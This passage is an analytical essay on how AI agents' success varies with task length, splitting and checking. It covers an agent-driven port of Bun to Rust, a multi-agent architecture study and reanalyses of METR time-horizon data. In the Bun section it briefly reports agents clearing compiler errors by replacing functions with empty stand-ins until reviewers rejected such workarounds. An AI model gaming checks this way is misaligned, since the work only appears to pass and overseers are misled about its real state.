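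Sumner used about 50 workflows, each a loop in which some agents did the work, others reviewed it and another applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

| Stage | How Sumner divided it | What checked the result |
|---|---|---|
| Write the translation rules | A guide to code patterns and a table of how long each piece of data stays in memory | Reviewing agents, then Sumner |
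| Translate the code | By file, after a trial with three files | Two reviewing agents per file |
| Make it compile | By crate, a unit of Rust code | The compiler and two reviewing agents |
| Make the commands run | By command | Running the command, and two reviewing agents |
| Pass the tests | By test file | Bun's existing tests, and two reviewing agents |

A reviewing agent saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. In one case, a reviewer found that new code would have released the same memory twice, even though it compiled and looked plausible.

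The first attempt at the full translation went wrong within about two minutes because agents sharing a copy of the code ran commands that set aside or discarded one another's changes. Sumner banned those commands and later spread the agents over four copies. At the next stage, agents got rid of compiler errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours. Both fixes support the view because they changed the process while the model stayed the same.

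The compiler produced about 16,000 errors, which the workflow sorted and shared out. When Bun's full test suite first ran, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. Sumner merged the new version after every test passed on six platforms. On one of these, Debian Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Rust drops certain debugging checks from the released program, so an action inside one of these checks still ran for developers but stopped running for users.

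Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used. The software developer Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the result works. He found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. But nobody has repeated the port by hand to test the estimate that it would take three engineers a year, and engineers are less likely to publish accounts of ports that failed.

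### Checks that most office work lacks

The old version of Bun already defined almost everything the new one should do. An agent translating a file could compare its work with the original line by line. The tests were written in TypeScript and did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so they worked on the new version without changes. The 11 days do not include the years spent building that test suite.

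Few office assignments come with a correct result to check the work against. The managers' report for June, for example, can't be checked against May's, because the figures are supposed to be different. A reviewing agent could read the June report critically, but no test would fail if the report's explanation for a drop in sales were wrong.

Some office work resembles the Bun port. When a company moves its accounts to a new system, each customer's balance should stay the same, and a script can compare thousands of balances in seconds. Converting documents to a new template or merging two customer databases allows similar checks. The port is therefore good evidence about large translation jobs, but much weaker evidence about design, advice or planning.

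### When does splitting help?

Even without checks, splitting could help if an agent becomes less reliable as it works. Suppose its chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the scale and k is the shape within a single task, above 1 if the hazard rate rises as the task goes on. Now split the task into n equal parts, each started afresh by a new agent or by the same agent with a cleared memory. Each part takes time t/n, so its chance of success is exp(−(t/(ns))^k). If the parts fail independently, the chance that all n succeed is this number multiplied by itself n times:

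success after splitting = exp(−n × (t/(ns))^k) = exp(−n^(1−k) × (t/s)^k)

The effect of splitting the work depends on n^(1−k). When k is 1, this factor equals 1 and splitting makes no difference. When k is above 1, the factor is less than 1 and splitting lowers the risk of failure, because each part ends before the agent reaches the riskier later stages. When k is below 1, the factor is more than 1 and splitting raises the risk, because failure is most likely at the start and each part adds another start. For example, an agent that usually fails by misreading the brief would have more chances to do so, since each part has its own brief.

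In practice, someone also has to join the n parts. If each of the n − 1 joins works with probability j, the chance of success is multiplied by j^(n−1). The table shows a task that an agent completes half the time when it does the whole task in one run.

| k | Undivided | Four parts, joins never fail | Four parts, joins work 95% of the time | Four parts, joins work 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
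| 0.6 | 50% | 30% | 26% | 18% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 43% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 71% | 61% | 43% |

Without checks, splitting the work helps only in the bottom row, and only if each join between the parts works at least 89% of the time. A reader can't tell which row applies to a given job from success curves across many different tasks.

The Bun port had one of these failures in joining separate pieces of work. One agent used a temporary value of 64 for a storage setting and left a comment saying that a later phase should replace it, but nobody did. This lowered the limit on the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it.

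Joining costs also limit how finely it makes sense to divide the work. Write c for −ln j, which is about 0.05 when joins work 95% of the time. For k above 1, success is highest when each part has the length

best length = s × (c/(k − 1))^(1/k)

The best length for each part does not depend on t, the length of the whole task. Suppose an agent has k = 1.5 and completes half of eight-hour tasks, and joins between parts work 95% of the time. The best parts are then a little over two hours long, whether the whole job takes eight hours or forty. Dividing a 40-hour job into 18 such parts raises the chance of success from 0.04% to about 7%, but the agent still fails about 93% of the time. Each further part adds the same risk as the one before, so good division turns a rising hazard rate into a constant one.

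### Checking the parts

Checks can do more than splitting alone. Suppose an agent repeats a piece of work until it passes a check. If the agent gets the piece right with probability p and the check catches a share d of the failures, then the piece that finally passes is correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

The table applies this to an agent with a constant hazard rate (k = 1) and a half-life of eight hours. The check catches 90% of failures and never rejects good work, each new attempt is independent of the last, and joins never fail. The amount of work includes every attempt and is measured in the hours a person would need.

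| | 8-hour job: success | 8-hour job: work done | 40-hour job: success | 40-hour job: work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50% | 8 hours | 3% | 40 hours |
| One check at the end | 91% | 15 hours | 24% | 312 hours |
| A check every two hours | 93% | 9 hours | 69% | 47 hours |

Splitting makes no difference by itself when k is 1, but it lets the check catch a mistake before the agent has built much on top of it. This probably explains the Bun port better than any benefit from fresh starts. But the advantage depends heavily on how many failures the check catches. If it caught only half, success on the 40-hour job with a check every two hours would drop from 69% to 16%. Repeated attempts also aren't really independent, because an agent that has misunderstood a tax rule will probably misunderstand it again.

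### Google's comparison of five architectures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, tested division of work on a much wider range of tasks. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, agents work separately and a program combines their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the members debate until they agree. A hybrid team has a lead agent and also lets members message one another.

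| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| WorkBench (email, calendars, customer records) | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
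| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The 80.8% gain is relative, since a centralised team raised success in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, or by 28 percentage points. In one example, three agents separately examined regulation and news, company filings, and effects on operations, and the lead agent combined their findings. The result shows that parallel search helps with questions that take an expert 15 to 30 minutes, but not that it would help with a week-long assignment. On WorkBench, the closest of the six benchmarks to ordinary office work, teams made little difference.

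PlanCraft requires steps in a strict order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, a second the inventory and a third the crafting, though only the third job was necessary. Independent teams had the worst result, a drop from 56.8% to 17.0%.

Defenders of better division could reasonably say that the study tested bad division, because the researchers fixed the types of team in advance and no sensible manager would assign three people to make one wall. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%, which refutes the simpler idea that more agents generally help. But the study doesn't show how well agents would do if somebody chose a suitable division for each task.

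The token budget may also explain some of the losses. Kim and colleagues report that they gave all systems the same average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A single agent used about seven turns, or around 670 tokens per turn, while a hybrid team used 44 turns, or about 110 tokens per turn. A company that allowed more tokens might see smaller losses from using a team. The paper is inconsistent on this point, because it also describes the teams as using 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens, and its appendix allows a single agent 10 iterations but a centralised team up to 45. If teams did have more tokens or iterations, part of their gain in financial analysis could come from extra searching.

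The study reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times. This figure estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in how often tasks fail. The share of tasks that fail is only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high in teams as with a single agent.

### Where the 45% cut-off comes from

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They derive it from a regression with 20 coefficients, two of which determine the cut-off. With all quantities in standardised units, the effect of adding agents is

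0.040 − 0.236 × B

where B is the single agent's success, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero when B = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%.

The first coefficient is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone would put the cut-off anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The conversion to 45% is also puzzling, because the six benchmarks imply an average single-agent success rate of about 46%, and a point above the average can't be 45%.

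The second coefficient makes the benefit shrink as the single agent gets better. It looks convincing if all 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture count as separate evidence (p = 0.004), but much less so after accounting for their coming from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues call the declining benefit their most robust finding, but the coefficient they cite for it shows only that scores are higher where the single agent's score is higher. The stricter test does support a related pattern, that architectures that spread errors more do worse where a single agent is already good.

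The results for individual models give the idea some support. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano solved 5% of the tasks alone and 25–35% in teams, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 70% alone and 30–55% in teams. Each figure comes from only 20 tasks, so a single-agent score that was low by chance could make any team look good. The 45% cut-off is a poor predictor across whole benchmarks. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on WorkBench, where the single agent scored well above 45%, and centralised teams did worse than a single agent on Terminal-Bench, where it scored well below 45%.

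Kim and colleagues later tested three newer models on web research. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. The weaker agents gained more, as the rule predicts, but GPT-5.2 still gained a little at the supposed cut-off. The regression also wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would do best for all three models, when either centralised or decentralised teams did.

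### Newer tests of splitting

Smaller studies from 2026 help to explain these mixed results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts. With equal numbers of thinking tokens, the single agent did as well or better, unless its ability to use its context (the text available to it) was sufficiently damaged, a problem that splitting the work could help with.

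Anchan and Sen formalize this idea in a model with two kinds of loss. An agent becomes less reliable as its context fills up (the "attention tax"), and each transfer to a fresh agent loses some information (the "handoff tax"). Splitting the work helps once the attention tax it avoids is greater than the handoff tax. In an invented example, an agent reconciling a ledger fails on about 1% of entries at first, 5% by the 22nd entry and 19% by the 100th.

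They then tested the model on a ledger task, using one AI model. They measured how accuracy fell as a single agent worked, and how much worse performance was after a handoff than without one. From these two measurements alone, they predicted that a chain of agents doing five steps each would beat a single agent on ledgers of more than 10 steps. The chain won at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time.

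This is the best direct evidence that splitting the work can help with tasks like bookkeeping. However, Anchan and Sen tested no ledger shorter than 20 steps, so they have not shown that a single agent does better below the predicted crossover. A single agent can also get much of the benefit by replacing finished work in its context with a summary, although the summary may lose information, as a handoff does.

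Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, looked for the best number of agents to divide the work among. Each of 40 invented transactions required five decisions, such as which country's value-added tax applied and whether the customer had to account for it. Santos kept the tools, model and required decisions the same and changed only how many agents shared the decisions.

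| Division of the five decisions | Correct results |
|---|---|
| One agent | 72% |
| Two intermediate divisions | 83% each |
| Five agents | 77% |

This pattern would arise if performance were lost in joining the agents' work. The single wide agent tended to make its first mistake in choosing the country, while the five narrow agents tended to make theirs in the final decision, which needs all the earlier results. But the intermediate divisions' lead over the five agents did not meet the standard Santos had set in advance. A single agent with the same number of tokens but no coordinating program came within 6.5 percentage points of one of the intermediate divisions, and the difference could have been chance. When Santos inserted one false but correctly formatted record, performance fell most in the most divided systems, presumably because the later agents had no evidence that the record was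 false.

### People who divide the work

Someone has to decide how to divide the work, and so far people seem to do this much better than software. Anchan and Sen cite a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which a division designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 on a task with a lot of context. Frameworks that automatically set up teams of agents failed on the same task, and on most others they did worse than sampling several answers from one model and taking the most common one.

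Sumner's role in the Bun port was similar. He spent about three hours working out the translation rules with Claude before any agent wrote code, then watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and changed them when they went wrong. He had written the first version of Bun and had once translated a large program between languages by hand. The port doesn't meet the definition of autonomous execution, although it saved an enormous amount of labour.

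A person who supervises an agent also has to decide how many steps to let it take before checking. Suppose the bookkeeper gives the eight one-hour subtasks of the accounts close to an agent. Each check takes her 15 minutes and finds any mistake. If there is one, she redoes by hand every subtask since the last check. The table shows how much of her own time the close takes on average.

| Bookkeeper checks | Agent gets 92% of subtasks right | Agent gets 99% of subtasks right |
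|---|---|---|
| After every subtask | 2 h 40 min | 2 h 05 min |
| After every two | 2 h 16 min | 1 h 10 min |
| After every four | 2 h 51 min | 49 min |
| Only at the end | 4 h 15 min | 52 min |

With the weaker agent she should check after every two subtasks, and with the better one after every four. The better agent saves her almost an hour and a half if she checks at those intervals, but only 35 minutes if she checks after every subtask with both agents. A company that keeps its old division of work may therefore see little benefit from a better model, even when the model could handle much longer stretches alone.

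The calculation makes long stretches look better than they are, because checking four subtasks usually takes longer than checking one. It also assumes that the bookkeeper could do the work herself. A manager who commissions a 3D model because she can't make one would have trouble dividing the job, and might not notice a bad part until a client complained.

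## Whether success falls at a threshold or gradually

Researchers have described the success of similar agents both as dropping sharply beyond a certain task length and as declining gradually, partly because they have no common measure of what counts as sudden. The difference matters to a manager whose agent is reliable on two-hour tasks and who wants to try longer ones. If success drops sharply at some length, she should stay well below it, but if it declines gradually, a task twice as long may still be worth trying.

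### A measure of sharpness

A simple measure is how many times longer a task must be for an agent's success rate to fall from 80% to 20%. If the ratio is 2, an agent that completes 80% of four-hour tasks completes only 20% of eight-hour ones, which most people would call a threshold. If it is 100, the agent's success rate doesn't fall to 20% until tasks take 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

With a constant hazard rate, S(t) = 2^(−t/h) passes 80% at 0.32h and 20% at 2.32h, so

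ratio = ln 0.2 / ln 0.8 = 7.2

The half-life h cancels out, so the ratio is the same for weak and strong agents. On METR's curve the odds of success are (h/t)^β. They are 4 at 80% and 1/4 at 20%, a 16-fold fall, so

ratio = 16^(1/β)

The ratio is 16 when β = 1, 4 when β = 2 and 256 when β = 0.5. Because METR's curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic time scale, the ratio also equals (50% horizon / 80% horizon)². For the Weibull curves that Hamilton fitted, the ratio is 7.2^(1/κ).

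| Result | 80%-to-20% ratio |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 7.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from METR's published horizons | 15 |
| GPT-5, from METR's published horizons | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, from METR's published horizons (old suite) | 115 |
| Typical agent in Hamilton's fits (κ = 0.6) | 27 |
| Humans in Hamilton's fits (κ = 0.37) | about 210 |
| OpenAI's agents on its own research tasks, March 2026 | 16 |
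| OpenAI's agents on its own research tasks, October 2026 | 66 |
| Language models on office tasks, MIT study | over 10 billion |

All of these measured curves fall more gradually than they would under a constant hazard rate. The MIT figure implies that success would not fall from 80% to 20% over any range of task lengths an employer could assign. OpenAI's two figures are rough because each comes from only two neighbouring groups of tasks. The three figures from METR's horizons are probably somewhat too high because they predate METR's (2026) correction to its fitting procedure.

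### Why curves across different tasks look gradual

A mixture of easy and hard tasks flattens a success curve in the same way as a mixture of more and less able people. Suppose the hazard rate is constant within every task, but half of the tasks at every length are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours.

| Human time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on all tasks |
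|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 16 hours | almost 0% | 50% | 25% |

In the last column, the hazard rate seems to decline. A constant rate that gives 73% success at one hour would give 28% at four hours and less than 1% at 16. The agent seems to have a 27% chance of failing in the first hour but only 4% in the seventeenth, when almost all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. For each half of the tasks, the length at which the agent succeeds 20% of the time is 7.2 times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For the two halves together, it is 32 times.

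*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this problem applies to any METR curve with β of 1 or less. Such a curve could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, as long as the rates differ from task to task. β is 1 or less when the curve's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, as in METR's published figures for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

In the family of models that Zhao studies, success within a task could fall much more sharply than the curve across tasks, but not more gradually, because the shape within a task, k, must be at least as large as β, or as κ if the curve is a Weibull. Hamilton's κ of about 0.6 therefore does not support the declining hazard rates that Ord inferred from it. Zhao points out that Ord's original paper mentioned this effect of averaging in a footnote.

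### How consistent agents are on the same task

METR usually runs a model several times on each task, so its data can be used to check whether tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The expected share would be about 60% if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length.

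An agent with an 80% success rate on five monthly tasks may therefore do four of them correctly every month and fail the fifth every month, rather than failing each about one month in five, as an employer might expect. Consistent failure on one task is easier to manage, because a few trial runs would show which task needs a person.

Consistent failure also limits the value of trying again. In the example above, an easy 16-hour task takes two attempts on average and a hard one takes 65,536, so the agent's overall success rate of one quarter doesn't mean that four attempts will usually be enough.

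### What repeated runs can reveal

Zhao uses this consistency to estimate k. Suppose the agent completes a task of length t with probability

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

where Z is the difficulty of that particular task. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is p², which doubles the exponent:

p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

The last expression is the chance of one success on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Since this is true for every value of Z, it is also true of the average over all tasks, provided that long and short tasks have the same spread of difficulty. In terms of the success curve S,

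chance of two successes at length t = S(2^(1/k) × t)

If the hazard rate is constant (k = 1), an agent is as likely to succeed at two tasks of the same length as at one task twice that length. If k is 2, the matching single task is 1.4 times as long, and if k is 0.5, it is four times as long.

The example gives the right answer. On four-hour tasks, the chance that two runs both succeed is 36%, the average of 0.06² and 0.84², and a single run on eight-hour tasks also succeeds 36% of the time. Eight hours is twice four, so k must be 1, even though the success curve alone suggested a declining hazard.

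Strong agreement between runs points to a higher k because it means that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. These differences flatten the curve across tasks, so if that curve is still fairly steep, success on individual tasks must fall even more steeply.

### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's data, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. The releases share 155 tasks, so the newer one is not an independent test of the results from the older one. Zhao counts a model as leading if its 50% horizon is at least 100 minutes.

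Runs that METR launched together may have the same outcome for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a server fault, and this would make k look too high. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches, with more than an hour between batches. The table shows how many leading models had a 95% interval for k entirely above 1.

| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
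|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| All pairs, only tasks with estimated human times | not available | 0 of 6 |

For the older release, the estimates from different batches range from k = 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.5 to k = 4.1 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At these values, success on a task would fall from 80% to 20% when the task became only 1.6 to 2.4 times longer, which is close to a threshold. In the curves that Zhao fitted across tasks for the same models, the same fall occurs when tasks become 12 to 23 times longer. But the estimates of k are imprecise, and the interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 1.6 to 33.

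The evidence against a declining hazard doesn't depend on the Weibull formula. Zhao proves that if the average hazard rate never rises as tasks get longer, succeeding twice on tasks of a given length is at most as likely as succeeding once on tasks twice as long. All five leading models in the older release exceeded this limit, as did three of the five that could be tested in the newer one. No model in Zhao's main analyses had an interval for k entirely below 1, though Zhao counts this only as a failure to find a declining hazard.

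The result is much weaker in the newer release. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human participants, the result disappeared for all ten leading models. Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, which would reduce the number of models showing the result even if k were unchanged, but the estimates also moved towards a constant hazard. Across all eligible models, the median estimate corresponds to a k of about 1.5 with every task included, 1.3 with measured times only and 1.0 with estimated times only. Zhao suggests that differences between the groups of tasks or errors in the human times could explain this, but could not establish either. Zhao did not separate measured from estimated times for the strongest result, which comes from the comparison between batches in the older release.

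### The assumptions behind a rising hazard

Zhao's conclusions also depend on four assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm. Runs from different batches must be independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. Long tasks must have the same spread of difficulty as short ones, and METR's formula must describe the success curve correctly. Finally, METR must not have chosen which tasks to rerun based on how earlier runs turned out.

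Even if all of this holds, k describes what happens within a task only if an eight-hour task is like the first eight hours of a longer one. Office work often isn't like that. For example, a week-long audit may be harder from the start than a one-day accounts close. If longer tasks are harder throughout, k can be above 1 even though the agent is no more likely to fail near the end of a task than at the beginning. Zhao accepts that METR's data are compatible with both this explanation and a risk of failure that rises during a task.

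Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results gives reason to question the assumption about METR's formula. They used item-response theory, the statistical method behind the scoring of many exams, to estimate the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models. METR's formula implies that a task gets harder by the same amount with each doubling of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily below and above that range. On all 12 measures they tried, their two statistical models predicted results on new tasks better than a version of METR's formula did.

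As a result, moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model whose horizon lies in the flat region has a plateau in its success curve, so a single 80%-to-20% ratio describes it badly. The flat region probably doesn't explain all of Zhao's result, which still held for four of five leading models in the older release and nine of ten in the newer after tasks shorter than eight minutes were removed. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume the pattern continues beyond them, so success could level off again or drop sharply on longer tasks.

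### Disagreement about the 80% horizon

Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length also make the 80% horizon harder to define. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026) separates a "typical" horizon, for a task of average difficulty for its length, from a "marginal" one, for a task picked at random. The marginal horizon is shorter because an agent's success rate on easy tasks can't exceed 100%, while hard tasks can lower the average a lot. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 48 seconds. METR's figure was 15 minutes.

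Moss first argued that METR reports something like the typical horizon and so overstates the length of task agents can do reliably by a factor of about ten. People who work with METR objected in the comments that METR fits its curve to all runs on all tasks of each length, so hard tasks already affect the result. Moss conceded that METR does not calculate the typical horizon. A statistician who works with METR suggested that Moss's marginal figures were also too low because the analysis treated rough guesses of how long tasks take humans as measurements. The statistician's own model distinguished the two and gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models.

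An employer who assigns varied tasks needs the marginal horizon. Neither horizon gives the success rate on a particular task, which an employer needs when assigning the same task every month.

### Puzzles with more pieces

Researchers can separate the effect of length from differences between tasks by making one task longer. Shojaee and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Thinking* by adding discs, checkers or blocks to puzzles. They compared models that write out long reasoning before answering, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek's V3. The models without reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Both kinds failed every time on large puzzles, which Shojaee and colleagues took as a sign of a fundamental limitation.

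Success can seem to drop suddenly to zero just because the number of moves a puzzle requires grows quickly. The Towers of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each new disc roughly doubles the work. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, however many it has already made, its chance of completing the shortest solution without an error is about 77% with 8 discs, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12.

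| Discs | Moves | Chance of a complete solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Plotted against the number of discs, this would look like a collapse at around ten discs, though the model never becomes less reliable on each move. With a constant hazard rate, success falls from 80% to 20% when the number of moves grows 7.2 times, which takes fewer than three extra discs. To show a true threshold, success on the puzzles would have to fall more sharply than this when plotted against moves.

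*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the original paper's scoring confused an inability to reason with a limit on how much text a model can produce. For example, if each move takes ten tokens to write, a ten-disc solution needs about 10,000 tokens and a 15-disc solution about 330,000. A model with a limit between these would reach a real threshold, but it might still know the procedure. The comment also argues that some puzzles had no solution and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

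An agent with tools could write a short program that prints the moves for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues' run made a million moves without an error, which is about the number needed to solve the puzzle with 20 discs.

### Longer strings of the same operation

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks in which the work grows in proportion to length. In one task, the model replaced every letter in a string with the next letter of a short alphabet. In another it added two long numbers, and in a third it multiplied strings of symbols used in quantum physics. The models had no calculators or other tools, and an answer counted only if every character was right. The table shows the length at which each model's success rate fell below 50%.

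| Model | Letters replaced (13-letter alphabet) | Digits in each number added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 167 | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 | 244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 |

Success fell more sharply than a constant error rate predicts in all 19 combinations of model and task version. The fitted curves give 80%-to-20% ratios of about 1.9 to 5.2, compared with 7.2 for a constant error rate. These ratios correspond to a Weibull k of roughly 1.2 to 3. Hou and colleagues tried four formulas for the fall, but all fitted about equally well, so they could not determine its exact form.

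The models rank differently in the two columns. Grok 4 could replace more than three times as many letters as Claude 4 Sonnet, but Claude could add numbers more than three times as long as Grok could. The length at which success collapsed depended on both the operation and the model, so these lengths don't measure a general ability to complete long tasks.

The experiment also does not show that the models became less accurate as they worked through a string. Hou and colleagues scored only whole answers, so on long strings a model may have made more mistakes from the first letter onwards. Zhao's analysis has the same ambiguity. Hou and colleagues also put ten problems in each prompt, so doubling the string's length also roughly doubled the reply's length.

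Splitting the strings helped, as the splitting formula predicts when k is above 1. On the quantum symbols, dividing each problem in two raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's 50% length from about 80 symbols to 136, and dividing it in three raised the length to 155. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit when it put the pieces back together. Even when every piece was correct, it joined two pieces correctly only 82% of the time and three pieces 76% of the time.

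### A ledger scored line by line

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) recorded each mistake as it happened. The main model, Qwen3-8B, received 400 records one at a time, each with a code, two numbers and a random piece of text. For each record, it had to continue a count, copy the code in capitals, add the numbers and copy the text. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Serval turned off the model's written reasoning and left its own answers, including wrong ones, in the conversation.

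Of the three abilities that Serval tracked, only one got worse as the run went on. The model kept count without an error for 8,000 steps, and its errors in copying codes and adding numbers stayed at about 0.4% to 0.5% per step. But its hazard rate for recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, and a second machine gave almost the same result. If the rate were constant within each half, success at recognising duplicates would fall from 80% at about step 120 to 20% at about step 310, a ratio of 2.6 between the two step counts.

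This is a rising hazard observed directly within one task, and it rose because the later steps were harder, not simply because the run had gone on longer. When a code reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed it about as often late in the run as early on. It did worse on codes that reappeared after 150 or 300 steps, which by design could happen only late. It also reported duplicates that weren't there, once in the first half and 39 times in the second, probably because it had more earlier codes to confuse with the new ones.

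The model kept count reliably only in the plain version of the task. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the model lost count in all 20 runs. In a 200-step version of this test, it lost count in 15 of 20 runs, but in none when the test software stated the correct count just before each record. An agent at work would need another reliable source for the count.

Larger Qwen3 models recognised duplicates far better. After step 173, the hazard rate was 1.3% per step for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.16% for the 14-billion model and 0.05% for the 32-billion model. The largest model also tended to fail early or not at all. Five of its 20 runs went wrong within 25 steps, and six lasted all 400 without error. Serval considers this pattern tentative, but a mixture of good and bad runs would produce it and would make the average hazard seem to decline.

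### From artificial tasks to office work

The models in these three experiments date from 2025 or earlier and worked without tools, so the results don't show whether the leading models of late 2026 still collapse on such tasks, or at what length. An agent in an office would use software for much of this work, as it would for Sinha and colleagues' running totals, so the lengths at which these models collapsed are a poor guide to how much bookkeeping an agent can do. Even among practical tasks, METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer visually than for its software tasks.

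The cause Serval identified could still matter in workplace tasks. An agent that checks invoices for duplicates from memory must compare each new invoice with all the earlier ones, so a close with 400 invoices could be much more than twice as hard as one with 200. Searching the ledger instead would remove most of that difficulty.

If success on a single task falls as sharply as Zhao's higher estimates suggest, agents' success rate could rise suddenly for one job even if it rises gradually across a whole occupation. Suppose horizons double every four months and better models stretch the success curve without changing its shape. A job with an 80%-to-20% ratio of 2 would go from 20% success to 80% in four months. With a ratio of 16, typical of the curves across many tasks, the same improvement would take 16 months. Agents that usually fail to close a bookkeeper's accounts might therefore usually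 succeed within one or two model releases.

To test whether success falls at a threshold or gradually, researchers would need to give agents the same piece of real work at several lengths. Zhao suggests tasks in which each shorter version is the beginning of a longer one, with several runs at each length and some errors inserted deliberately to show whether the agent recovers. For the accounts close, researchers could give an agent the first 50, 100, 200 and 400 invoices from the same company and record when it makes its first uncorrected mistake.

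## Whether nearly finished work counts as failure

A success curve also depends on what the evaluator counts as success. An agent that meets 19 of an assignment's 20 requirements scores 95% under a rule that gives partial credit, but fails under one that requires all 20. The stricter rule can make the success rate drop steeply even when the quality of the work declines gradually. Researchers disagree about which score is more informative to an employer.

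### Twenty requirements

If an agent meets each of 20 requirements independently with probability p, its full-completion rate, the share of assignments on which it meets every requirement, is p^20. The same formula gives the success rate for a chain of 20 steps, even though these requirements can be met in any order and missing one doesn't affect the others.

The full-completion rate is 12% when p is 90%, 36% when p is 95%, and 82% when p is 99%. An agent that improves from 90% to 99% therefore gains nine percentage points in its average score and 70 in its full-completion rate. Longer assignments usually have more requirements, which also lowers the full-completion rate. At 95% per requirement, it falls from 77% with five requirements to 13% with 40, while the average score stays at 95%.

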